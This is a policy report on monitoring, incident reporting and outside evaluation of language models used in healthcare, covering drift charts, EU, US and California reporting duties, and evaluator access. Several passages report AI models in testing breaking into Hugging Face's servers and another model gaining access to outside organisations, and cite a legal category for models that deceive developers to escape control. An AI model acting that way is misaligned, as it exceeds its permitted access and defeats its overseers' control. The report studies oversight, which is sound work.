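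Drift, or a change in performance over time, can have ordinary causes, such as a hospital opening a cancer ward or doctors beginning to ask for shorter summaries. Dolin and colleagues argue for separate statistical tests of whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen. This is useful because new kinds of patients don't always cause more errors, and evaluators can detect a change in the data before they know the correct answers.

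One established method for detecting a fall in performance is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) control chart. It adds up small excesses over time, so it can detect a modest, lasting rise that no single week would reveal. The formula is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*), with *S*₀ = 0

where *x*ₜ is the number of errors in week *t* and *k* is a reference value between the normal number and the number that would cause concern. The chart gives an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds a limit *h*.

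Suppose a pharmacist checks 100 discharge drafts each week and normally finds two that omit an allergy. The hospital wants to know if the number doubles to four, so it sets *k* = 3 and *h* = 5.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions found, *x* | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Running total, *S* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 (alarm) |

If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, these settings give a false alarm about once in eight years and detect a doubling after six weeks on average. A lower limit would detect the change sooner but give more false alarms. Six weeks is still long enough for the hospital, at 200 summaries a day, to write 8,400 summaries with about 170 more omissions than at the earlier rate.

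A single chart can also hide a problem in one group of patients. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives the example of a system whose overall accuracy stays stable while it performs worse for some ethnic groups. A separate chart for each group would help, but each chart would include fewer cases, so problems would take longer to detect.

### When the developer changes the model

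Most hospitals use a model over the internet, on servers run by its developer or a cloud company. The developer can replace the model, adjust its filters or retire it, and the hospital may notice only that the answers have changed. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how to detect when a model becomes stale. With hosted models, it is at least as common for the hospital's evidence to be out of date because the model has been replaced with a newer one.

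Stanford keeps a set of test cases with clinician-approved answers for each new automation, and reruns it whenever a developer updates or retires the model. This is sensible for a fixed task, but Shah and colleagues found that such tests were not enough for the chat interface, where users can ask anything. The hospital also has to know when the model has been updated. It could run the same cases every night and compare error rates rather than individual answers, which vary from run to run even when the model hasn't changed. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* also suggests tracking the time and number of tokens per query, because a sudden shift may indicate a change in the model.

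After an update, the old baseline no longer applies, and the hospital needs several weeks of new data before its chart is useful again. If the developer releases another version in the meantime, the hospital may never have a stable baseline.

The judge can change as well. If a developer updates the model that grades the summaries, the measured error rate may rise even though the summaries are no worse. A hospital can check for this by having the judge regrade a fixed set of old summaries that clinicians have already marked.

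Saint-Luc avoids surprise updates by running an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, on its own server. Before an update, staff test the new version on medical exam questions and internal tasks. A group of doctors then tries it in practice for a fixed period, after which the hospital releases it to everyone or rejects it. The server cost $400,000, although the hospital also uses it for other work, and Griot and colleagues estimate that smaller models could run on equipment costing less than $50,000. This arrangement gives the hospital control over updates, but it also has to do testing that a supplier might otherwise do.

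### Who acts on an alarm

An alarm helps only if someone is responsible for responding to it. Keyes and colleagues want every monitoring plan to specify what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what that person should do. According to IHI, some organisations share responsibility for each model among a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT specialist. This makes sense because a rise in omitted allergies could come from the model, a broken data connection or a change in how nurses record allergies.

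If a charted value exceeds its limit, the discharge assistant's plan might require the chief pharmacist to switch the assistant off that day, the IT specialist to check the data supply, and the software company to rerun its tests on the previous version. Saint-Luc's team sorts reported incidents as they come in and reviews them all at a monthly meeting. Complaints about style can reasonably wait a month, but a wrong dose needs attention sooner.

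Many organisations have not yet worked out how to monitor models in live use. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Keyes and colleagues say that monitoring is expensive for hospitals with few resources, and that departments often disagree about what counts as success.

### What developers publish about health use

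Developers of consumer chatbots have far more conversations to study than any hospital. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages were about healthcare. One in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asked about healthcare each week, and more than 40 million people did so every day. Axios reported that users also asked 1.6 to 1.9 million questions about health insurance per week. OpenAI's *Keeping patients first* reported that most health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. At those times, a user may have no doctor to check the answer with.

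If one in 10,000 of the 40 million people who ask a health question each day got a dangerous answer, that would be 4,000 people a day. OpenAI therefore has enough conversations to find even very rare errors, but its published figures cover what people ask about, not whether the answers were right or what users did next. The company also chose which figures to publish, in documents that promote the use of AI in healthcare.

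A company can publish such figures without exposing anyone's conversations by having a model reduce each conversation to a general description and then counting the descriptions. In Stanford's well-documented method, GPT-4.1 rewrites each question as a short task without names, dates or quantities. For example, a doctor's detailed request about one woman's intensive care becomes "Summarize the patient's ICU stay". Another program converts these tasks into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and sorts them into 1,000 groups. Stanford then merged groups that were nearly the same, leaving 849. Requests for summaries were the most common, at 30% of questions. When clinicians checked 100 questions, they agreed with the assigned medical task 73.5% of the time on average, so the totals are approximate.

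Anthropic's tool Clio produces similar summaries of how people use Claude. According to Rao and colleagues, Clio's creators acknowledge that it cannot establish for certain what a user intended and that its findings may not apply to other companies' products. Protecting privacy also means losing detail. A group of only three conversations may identify somebody, so a careful publisher leaves it out, even though it may contain a rare and dangerous use of the model.

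### The proposal to join the data

Information about how a model is used in health care is split between developers, who have large volumes of usage logs, and hospitals, which have the patients' records. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments collect and connect the information each party holds, then use the results to decide on specific remedies. The US Food and Drug Administration does this when it finds a problem with a medicine and adds a warning or removes it from the market.

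| Kind of information | Who usually has it | What governments could request |
|---|---|---|
| Model integration and use | The company hosting the model | Volume of use by industry and region, minutes of downtime |
| Application use | The company that built the application | Purpose of requests, tools the model can use, anonymised chats from users who consent |
| Incidents and impacts | Mostly outside observers | Reports of harm, refused requests, closed accounts |

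For the discharge assistant, the developer knows the date of an update, the software company knows which hospitals received it, and the hospitals know how many patients had allergic reactions. An official with all three pieces of information could check whether reactions rose after the update only at the hospitals that received it, which none of the three parties could do alone.

Governments could ask companies for this information or require it by law. Stein and colleagues say that voluntary requests are more flexible but depend on companies' goodwill, while legal duties may be essential to obtain safety-critical information. Britain's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies and can require businesses to answer its surveys. Health data are more sensitive than payment totals, though, and linking an update to an allergic reaction requires much more detail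 than a monthly total provides. Stein and colleagues also warn that attackers could learn from data about misuse, and that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality.

Since 2024, companies have begun to publish some of the information in the first two rows. OpenAI now offers country-level statistics for download, described in its *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*. But *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a progress report by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, found little evidence that developers shared usage data, with Anthropic's reports an early exception. In March 2026, Rao and colleagues still described information sharing as immature. The EU AI Act includes duties to monitor high-risk systems and report serious incidents, but the first duties for high-risk uses apply only from December 2027. Governments have made much less progress on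 connecting the data than companies have on publishing totals.

Even if governments adopted the whole proposal, it would leave a gap for open-weight models. When a hospital runs a model on its own server, as Saint-Luc does, no outside host has usage data to hand over. A health service could partly fill this gap by requiring hospitals to store the model's name and version in the patient's file with every draft, so that researchers could later compare patients' outcomes between versions.

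## Reporting incidents: who must tell whom, and what the reports can show

Monitoring finds the problems that a hospital has chosen to measure, but incident reports from doctors and patients can also reveal problems that nobody expected. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, gives this as its first argument for adverse event reporting, in which a government collects accounts of harm from companies and users. Such systems already exist for vaccines and aircraft. The team expects reporting to cost less than many other rules, because a company has work to do only after something goes wrong, and sees reports as a complement to trials rather than a substitute.

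### Where reports get lost

In the example of the missed penicillin allergy, somebody first has to notice the harm. An allergic reaction is hard to miss, but if a summary leaves out a follow-up scan, a tumour may grow for a year before anyone finds it. Then somebody has to suspect the AI. The family doctor who prescribed the penicillin will probably blame the hospital doctor who signed the summary, because nothing in it shows that software drafted it.

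Even specialists can take days to connect an incident to the AI model that caused it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own test.

A doctor who suspects the assistant made an error has to know where to report it. The hospital's safety office, the software company, the model's developer and the device regulator may each have a form, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that too many separate systems cause "reporting fatigue". The doctor who signed the summary often knows most about the error but may fear being blamed for it.

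Whoever receives the report has to find out what happened, which requires the original draft, the signed version, the patient's record as it stood that day and the version of the model. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, warns that evidence is often scattered or lost before anyone notices an incident. Finally, other hospitals that use the assistant need a warning, but they may never get one if the report stays with the software company or in a confidential government file.

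Suppose the assistant harms 200 patients in a year. Doctors notice the harm in 120 cases, suspect the assistant in 40 of those and report 10, or 5% of the 200. These figures are invented, but low reporting is realistic. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that many people fail to report vaccine reactions even when the law requires it. Doctors in the Brussels pilot probably reported few of their chatbot's errors too.

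### What a count cannot show

If 10 reports arrive one year and 20 the next, the obvious conclusion is that the assistant has become more dangerous. But the number of reports depends on three things:

*R* = *N* × *h* × *s*

where *N* is the number of uses, *h* is the harm per use and *s* is the share of harms that people report. A regulator usually knows only *R*, although *h* is what it needs. The table shows four ways to get from 10 reports to 20.

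| | Uses | Harms per million uses | Harms | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 200 | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Next year, if the assistant got worse | 1 million | 400 | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Next year, if staff reported more | 1 million | 200 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Next year, if use doubled | 2 million | 200 | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Next year, if the assistant improved but use quadrupled | 4 million | 100 | 400 | 5% | 20 |

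Chance is another possible explanation. If nothing had changed, 30 reports over two years would still split at least as unevenly as 20 to 10 about one time in ten.

The companies that host models know how often the models are used but rarely publish the figures by sector. In a 2024 index that Bommasani and colleagues cite, developers scored an average of 15% for openness about the downstream impact of their models, their lowest score in any area. The share of harms that get reported is harder to find out, but a hospital can estimate it by having clinicians review a random sample of patient files and check how many of the harms they find were already in the reporting system.

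Drug safety agencies have a partial way around the missing numbers, which is to compare the mix of reports for one product with the mix for others. The proportional reporting ratio is

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

where *a* and *b* are the product's reports of one kind of harm and of all other kinds, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other products. Suppose 6 of 20 reports about one discharge assistant concern omitted allergies, compared with 10 of 200 reports about its competitors. The ratio is 0.30 / 0.05 = 6. The number of uses cancels out, and so does the share reported, provided people are equally likely to report each kind of harm. A high ratio is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't a rate of harm. A newspaper story about missed allergies at one hospital could produce the same ratio.

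One well-documented report can be more useful than any of these calculations. If it includes the patient's record, the draft and the model version, the software company can rerun the case and check whether the new draft also leaves out the allergy.

### The duties in force in December 2026

| Rule | What must be reported | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (applies in practice from December 2027) | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | The provider of a high-risk AI system | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
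| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | The model's developer | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", mostly linked to catastrophic risk or loss of control | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the public may also report | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
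| US device reporting | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way likely to do so if it happened again | Manufacturers; hospitals, for deaths and serious injuries | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA); hospitals normally report injuries to the manufacturer | Manufacturers 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed; hospitals 10 working days |
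| UK Yellow Card scheme | Suspected problems with a medicine or medical device, including software | Patients, carers and health workers, voluntarily | The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA | None; manufacturers have a separate legal duty, usually with a 15-day limit |

Banks and utilities have further rules of their own, and a national commission has proposed changes to the Yellow Card scheme.

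The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI until December 2027, and until August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amended *Article 113* of the EU AI Act lists the postponed rules.

Providers' duty to report serious incidents under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act formally began on 2 August 2026. The delay to the Act covers only Chapter III, as the law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and Article 73 is in a later chapter. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so on the most natural reading, no system has that status yet and no provider has anything to report. A hospital's duty to tell the provider about a serious incident is also postponed, because it is in Chapter III.

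Article 73 will cover less of medicine than its wording suggests. If an AI product is a medical device, Article 73 requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A death caused by a missed allergy would be reported to the device authorities under separate EU law. The article matters more for products outside device law. It covers indirect harm, and according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance gives the example of a doctor who acts on an AI system's wrong analysis. It also forbids a provider to change the system before telling the authorities if the change could affect the search for causes. A software company that fixes its prompt before reporting an incident could break this rule, even if it meant well.

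Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025 to developers whose models the EU considers to pose systemic risk, broadly models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The 2026 amendment did not delay it. A developer can show that it complies by following the safety chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers must comply with Article 55 whether or not they sign.

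ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that a developer that signs the Code of Practice must report a serious incident if its model caused it or is reasonably suspected of causing it. The developer must also look for incidents in news stories, research and public databases, and give users and other companies a way to report them. After the first report, it sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Until the high-risk rules start, this may be the only part of the AI Act that requires anyone to report a death caused by a model's medical error. The developer has no access to the patient's file, so it can report the death only if it learns of it from another source.

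**California.** The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers very little everyday medical harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evading control. A developer would not have to report deaths caused by a chatbot's bad triage advice, even if 60 people died in separate incidents.

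The break-in at Hugging Face suggests the threshold is high even for dangers the law covers. About 700 AI agents took part, but a state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. LawAI, a legal research group, thinks it is less clear whether the attack met the threshold. It points out that three of the law's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape control or monitoring. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack and has since asked California to strengthen the law, The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

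In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Laws similar to California's take effect on 1 January 2027 in New York (CIO Dive) and Illinois (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Both give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. They也use California's definition of an incident, so they won't give hospitals more information than they get now about errors such as omitted allergies.

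**Device reports.** The US and UK schemes for reporting medical device incidents fit the discharge assistant most closely, provided it counts as a medical device. Manufacturers' reporting duties don't normally cover a general chatbot that its maker doesn't sell for medical purposes, even if many people ask it about symptoms such as chest pain.

This also limits what a count of language-model reports in a device database could show. The FDA sorts device reports by brand and type of device, and a language model can be part of many types. An analyst would have to identify the devices that contain one and then read their reports, many of which may not mention the model. A low total would be weak evidence of safety, because it would leave out the consumer chatbots that millions of people use for health questions.

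### Public collections and their dependence on the news

Researchers who cannot see official reports often use public collections instead. The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI launched in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone. Editors review them, and most entries are based on news stories. The incident tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to sort that database's entries by type of risk and severity. The tracker makes the entries easier to analyse but adds no new incidents, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

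The AI Incidents Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses a machine-learning model to scan news reports for incidents and compile information about their impact, according to Bommasani and colleagues. This lets it cover far more newspapers than human editors could, though editors can examine each story more carefully.

All three collections depend on what journalists choose to cover. Journalists are more likely to cover one death after a long conversation with a famous chatbot than a thousand rashes after faulty discharge summaries. A rising total may reflect more press interest in AI as well as more harm. The Code of Practice doesn't fully solve this problem, since a developer that searches the press and these databases will mostly find incidents the press has already reported.

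The collections are still useful for learning what kinds of failure occur. Stein and colleagues note that researchers have used them to classify AI harms, and suggest that governments begin by searching public sources themselves because it costs little. Using the totals to compare hospitals with banks, or one developer with another, would be a mistake.

### Choices in designing a reporting system

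Bommasani and colleagues recommend making reporting mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. Stein and colleagues warn that under a voluntary system, the companies that share the most may not be typical. Combining the two is sensible, because a government can fine a company for failing to report but cannot reasonably fine a patient. In health, though, a duty on developers alone is not enough, because the hospital is much more likely to know that a patient was hurt. The hospital should be required to tell the supplier, and the supplier to tell the model's developer.

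Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that a developer could earn an exemption from mandatory reporting by testing its model sufficiently before release and publishing a summary. This would encourage testing, but that benefit does not justify losing the reports, which are most valuable for the failures that tests miss. A well-tested model can still omit a patient's allergy after a hospital connects it to a new records system.

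Aviation offers the best-known argument for protecting people who report. NASA, the US space agency, collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the aviation regulator, so pilots can admit mistakes to an agency that has no power to punish them. The same arrangement could help the doctor who signed the faulty summary. According to act legal, the European Commission has made clear that a developer does not admit wrongdoing by reporting a serious incident.

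The argument for accountability is that confidentiality can also protect a company from its customers. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, and companies may have trade secrets removed even from the copies that legislators see (CalMatters, 2025). LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what happens after a company reports. The state's first annual report on these incidents is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). It may contain very little, because none of the summer's break-ins met the threshold.

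Evidence from other fields favours using incident reports for learning, but only if somebody acts on them. Stein and colleagues cite research finding that incident reporting in healthcare works best when hospitals connect it to standard corrective actions. They also cite a finding that transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths in high-income countries but not elsewhere. One plausible explanation is that investigations need money and skilled staff. A government could keep the reporting doctor's name confidential and still publish the product's name, the fault and the remedy, which other hospitals need to know.

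Incident reporting rules can cover near misses as well as harms. A near miss is an error that could have hurt someone but did not, such as an omitted allergy that a pharmacist catches. Near misses are far more common than injuries, so reporting them can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. US medical device manufacturers already have to report some malfunctions that caused no injury, and California's category for deceptive models also doesn't require an injury.

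Bommasani and colleagues prefer to start with a narrow, clearly defined set of harms and widen it later, because earlier systems in other fields collected so many reports that the important ones were hard to find. This worry is more serious with language models, since Stanford's automated reviewer found more than two unsupported claims per summary, and no regulator could read a report about each. A practical rule might be to report an error only if it reached the signed record and a clinician could have caused serious harm by acting on it. Hospitals could count the other errors themselves.

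SB 53 also starts narrow, but it covers different harms from those suggested in the California report. Bommasani and colleagues mention harm to life, property or financial interests as possible triggers for reporting, which could include one patient's death or one family's lost savings. The state can widen the law later, but the first annual reports will contain no information about ordinary harms to help it decide whether to do so.

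Incident reports could go to one central body or to each sector's regulator. Bommasani and colleagues want them to reach the agencies with expertise and legal powers in each field. A medicines regulator, for example, knows what a dangerous dose is, and a bank supervisor knows what an unlawful refusal of credit looks like. But one update to a general-purpose model can make it omit patients' allergies in hospitals and applicants' debts in loan assessments in the same week, and each regulator might treat its few cases as isolated mistakes.

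Stein and colleagues propose that governments collect reports of AI-related incidents from the sector regulators in one place, and consider an ombudsman that citizens could report harm to. This would help people who don't know which regulator to contact, because the central body could send each report to the right one. It could also check whether reports from different sectors involve the same model version, if every form asked for the model's name and version.

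Somebody also has to decide which reports need attention first. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats this triage as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The work could be expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect far greater benefits. A body that can investigate only a few dozen cases a year would do better to choose cases that several hospitals have reported than to open a file on every complaint.

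## What access outside evaluators need and how they get it

An official investigating a missed allergy can learn only what the companies and the hospital reveal, and researchers who want to test a chatbot have the same problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. When developers give more access, they usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

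### Six levels of access

The table lists six levels of access, from the least sensitive to the most.

| Access | A question it can answer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Does a bank's chatbot give customers wrong advice about disputed payments? | Low, although a published flaw may help someone misuse the product |
| Programming interface with a fixed model version | Did the last update make the discharge assistant omit more allergies? | Patient data in the test cases may reach the developer |
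| Interface without safety filters | Does the model not know the answer to a question about poisoning, or did a filter block it? | A stolen password gives an attacker the unfiltered model |
| Usage data and logs | How often do omissions occur in real use, and for which patients? | Conversations reveal patients' illnesses and customers' debts |
| Internal documents | Did the developer know about a fault before release? | Loss of trade secrets, or of details that help attackers |
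| Model weights (the parameters) | What inside the model causes the fault? | Theft, after which nobody can recall the copy |

Outside evaluators can sometimes find a fault using only the public product, as Ramaswamy's team did with ChatGPT Health. They can seldom identify the cause this way, because the company can change any part of the product during the test. Most hospital and bank software is closed to the public, so an outsider who wants to test a hospital's discharge assistant needs an account from the hospital or the software company.

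A programming interface lets the tester's own software send requests directly to the model. The tester can then compare the versions from before and after an update by running the same patient records through both, but only if the developer keeps the old version available after the update. The formula used earlier for trials gives about 1,140 records per version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% in the share of summaries that omit an allergy. Using the same records for both versions should reduce that number. The tester also needs the software company's instructions to the model, because a test without them would evaluate the model alone and not the assistant.

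CAISI had access without the outer layer of safeguards when it compared GPT-5.5 with DeepSeek's model. A hospital has less use for such access, but if a poisons specialist asked about a lethal dose and got no answer, it would help the software company find out whether it needs a different filter or a different model.

Evaluators can use logs, unlike test cases, to measure how often a product fails in ordinary use, which is usually what a hospital most wants to know. Deleting names from logs does not make them safe to share, because a rare disease and an admission date may be enough to identify a patient.

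Internal documents include the developer's own test results and records of its decisions. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. Internal documents might show a bank, for example, that the developer released the model despite having seen it invent figures in long documents.

An evaluator with the weights can keep one version of the model indefinitely and can read or change its internal signals, as in the experiments on test awareness that Li's team cites. But the weights contain no record of what doctors asked, and a laboratory with a complete copy of the model but no logs could not tell how many allergies the discharge assistant omitted last week. For most questions about a hospital or bank product, evaluators would learn more from a fixed version and a sample of logs than from the weights, and developers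 have much less reason to refuse that access.

### Access by agreement

AISI can test closed models before release only because developers let it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain that it would need new legislation to compel developers to give it access.

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Anthropic had already left AISI out of its release of Mythos 5.1, which it offered only to a group of US organisations.

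The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the first press report of the request and the Telegraph's report of the reversal. Since Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report, AISI probably lost access for longer. The reversal permits developers to share their models but does not require them to.

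The interruption probably had little effect on hospitals, because AISI mostly looks for severe misuse and anyone can test a model once it is on sale. But a medical tester who relied on the same kind of agreement could lose access just as suddenly, perhaps in the middle of a study. Agreements still have an advantage, because a willing developer will explain how its model works and help with the set-up, while a developer under compulsion may provide only what the law demands.

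The White House completed a voluntary US framework for testing AI models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for information and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration has since declined to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much access the government's testers get, or whether any of the tests concern medicine or finance.

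### Access by law in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office, so it does not depend on developers' goodwill. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the main powers as a sequence designed to escalate. The table summarises the relevant articles, most of which appear in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act.

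| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 88 | Only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, but national authorities can ask it to act |
| 89 | Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer |
| 90 | A panel of scientific experts can alert the AI Office to a risk at EU level |
| 91 | The Commission can demand documents and information |
| 92 | The AI Office can evaluate a model, and the Commission can demand access to it |
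| 93 | The Commission can ask a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | The Commission can fine developers, up to 3% of yearly sales |

A full case would run roughly like this:

1. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer.
2. The Commission sends a request for information, with a deadline and a warning about fines for false or incomplete answers.
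3. If the answers are insufficient to judge whether the developer complies, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it consults a board of member states and begins an evaluation under European Commission's *Article 92*.
4. The Commission issues a decision that specifies what access it wants, why, and by when.
5. If the evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can request the measures in European Commission's *Article 93*, including withdrawal of the model.
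6. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) gives the details of steps 4 and 6. The Commission can demand a programming interface, source code, model weights, the servers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state during a conversation. It can ask for everything the developer's own employees can use. The developer must not impose limits that seriously obstruct the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This is valuable because a developer that can read the test questions could train its next model on them.

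The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. To judge their independence, it considers whether they share owners or staff with a model developer and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. This could count against many of the most experienced evaluators, since developers are often their clients. To protect trade secrets, the Commission normally shows its full file only to named outside lawyers and experts working for the developer.

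In an emergency, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it has preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act and sees an urgent risk of serious damage to health. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026 and gives the Commission five years from an infringement to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

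These powers are poorly suited to ordinary medical errors. One hospital's missed allergy is not a systemic risk, and it does not show that the model's developer broke the Act. The case for using the powers would be stronger if one update caused the same omission in hundreds of hospitals, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health that spreads through many products. The software company could also complain if the developer had failed to provide the documentation that Article 53 requires. The hospital would have to complain to a national authority, which could then ask the Commission to act, but the Commission would not have to agree.

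### The first EU cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the first requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

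OpenAI and Anthropic attracted particular attention because of break-ins during the summer, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission reports that the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

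Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Both break-ins happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The lawyers' argument is closer to the wording of the exemption, but courts may have to settle the question. If the argument succeeds, a developer could have a duty to reduce one model's risks and still face no penalty under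 the Act for a dangerous test of its next model.

The exemption matters less for the discharge assistant, because its model is already on sale. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the Commission's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The last topic is the most relevant to health, because the answers could show whether developers look for medical errors at all, if the Commission publishes them.

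### Private auditors and levels of assurance

Governments could also leave much of the work to private auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing", in which outside experts check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The auditors would see confidential information and examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The team also proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

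At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their findings mainly cover one system. At AAL-2, they get more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced, but say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

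The levels would help a hospital judge what "audited" means in a sales brochure, because an auditor who reran the developer's tests has much better evidence than one who only read the results. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They would combine occasional deep reviews, a new review after each major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring in between. This approach suits products whose models change often.

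To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The proposal suggests that an AI model could summarise material too sensitive even for that. A summary would be a weak form of access on its own, since it can leave out a damaging paragraph.

The main objection to private auditing is that the company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports too many faults may not get the next contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select, and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. If that body also assigned auditors to companies, auditors would have little reason to please the companies they audit.

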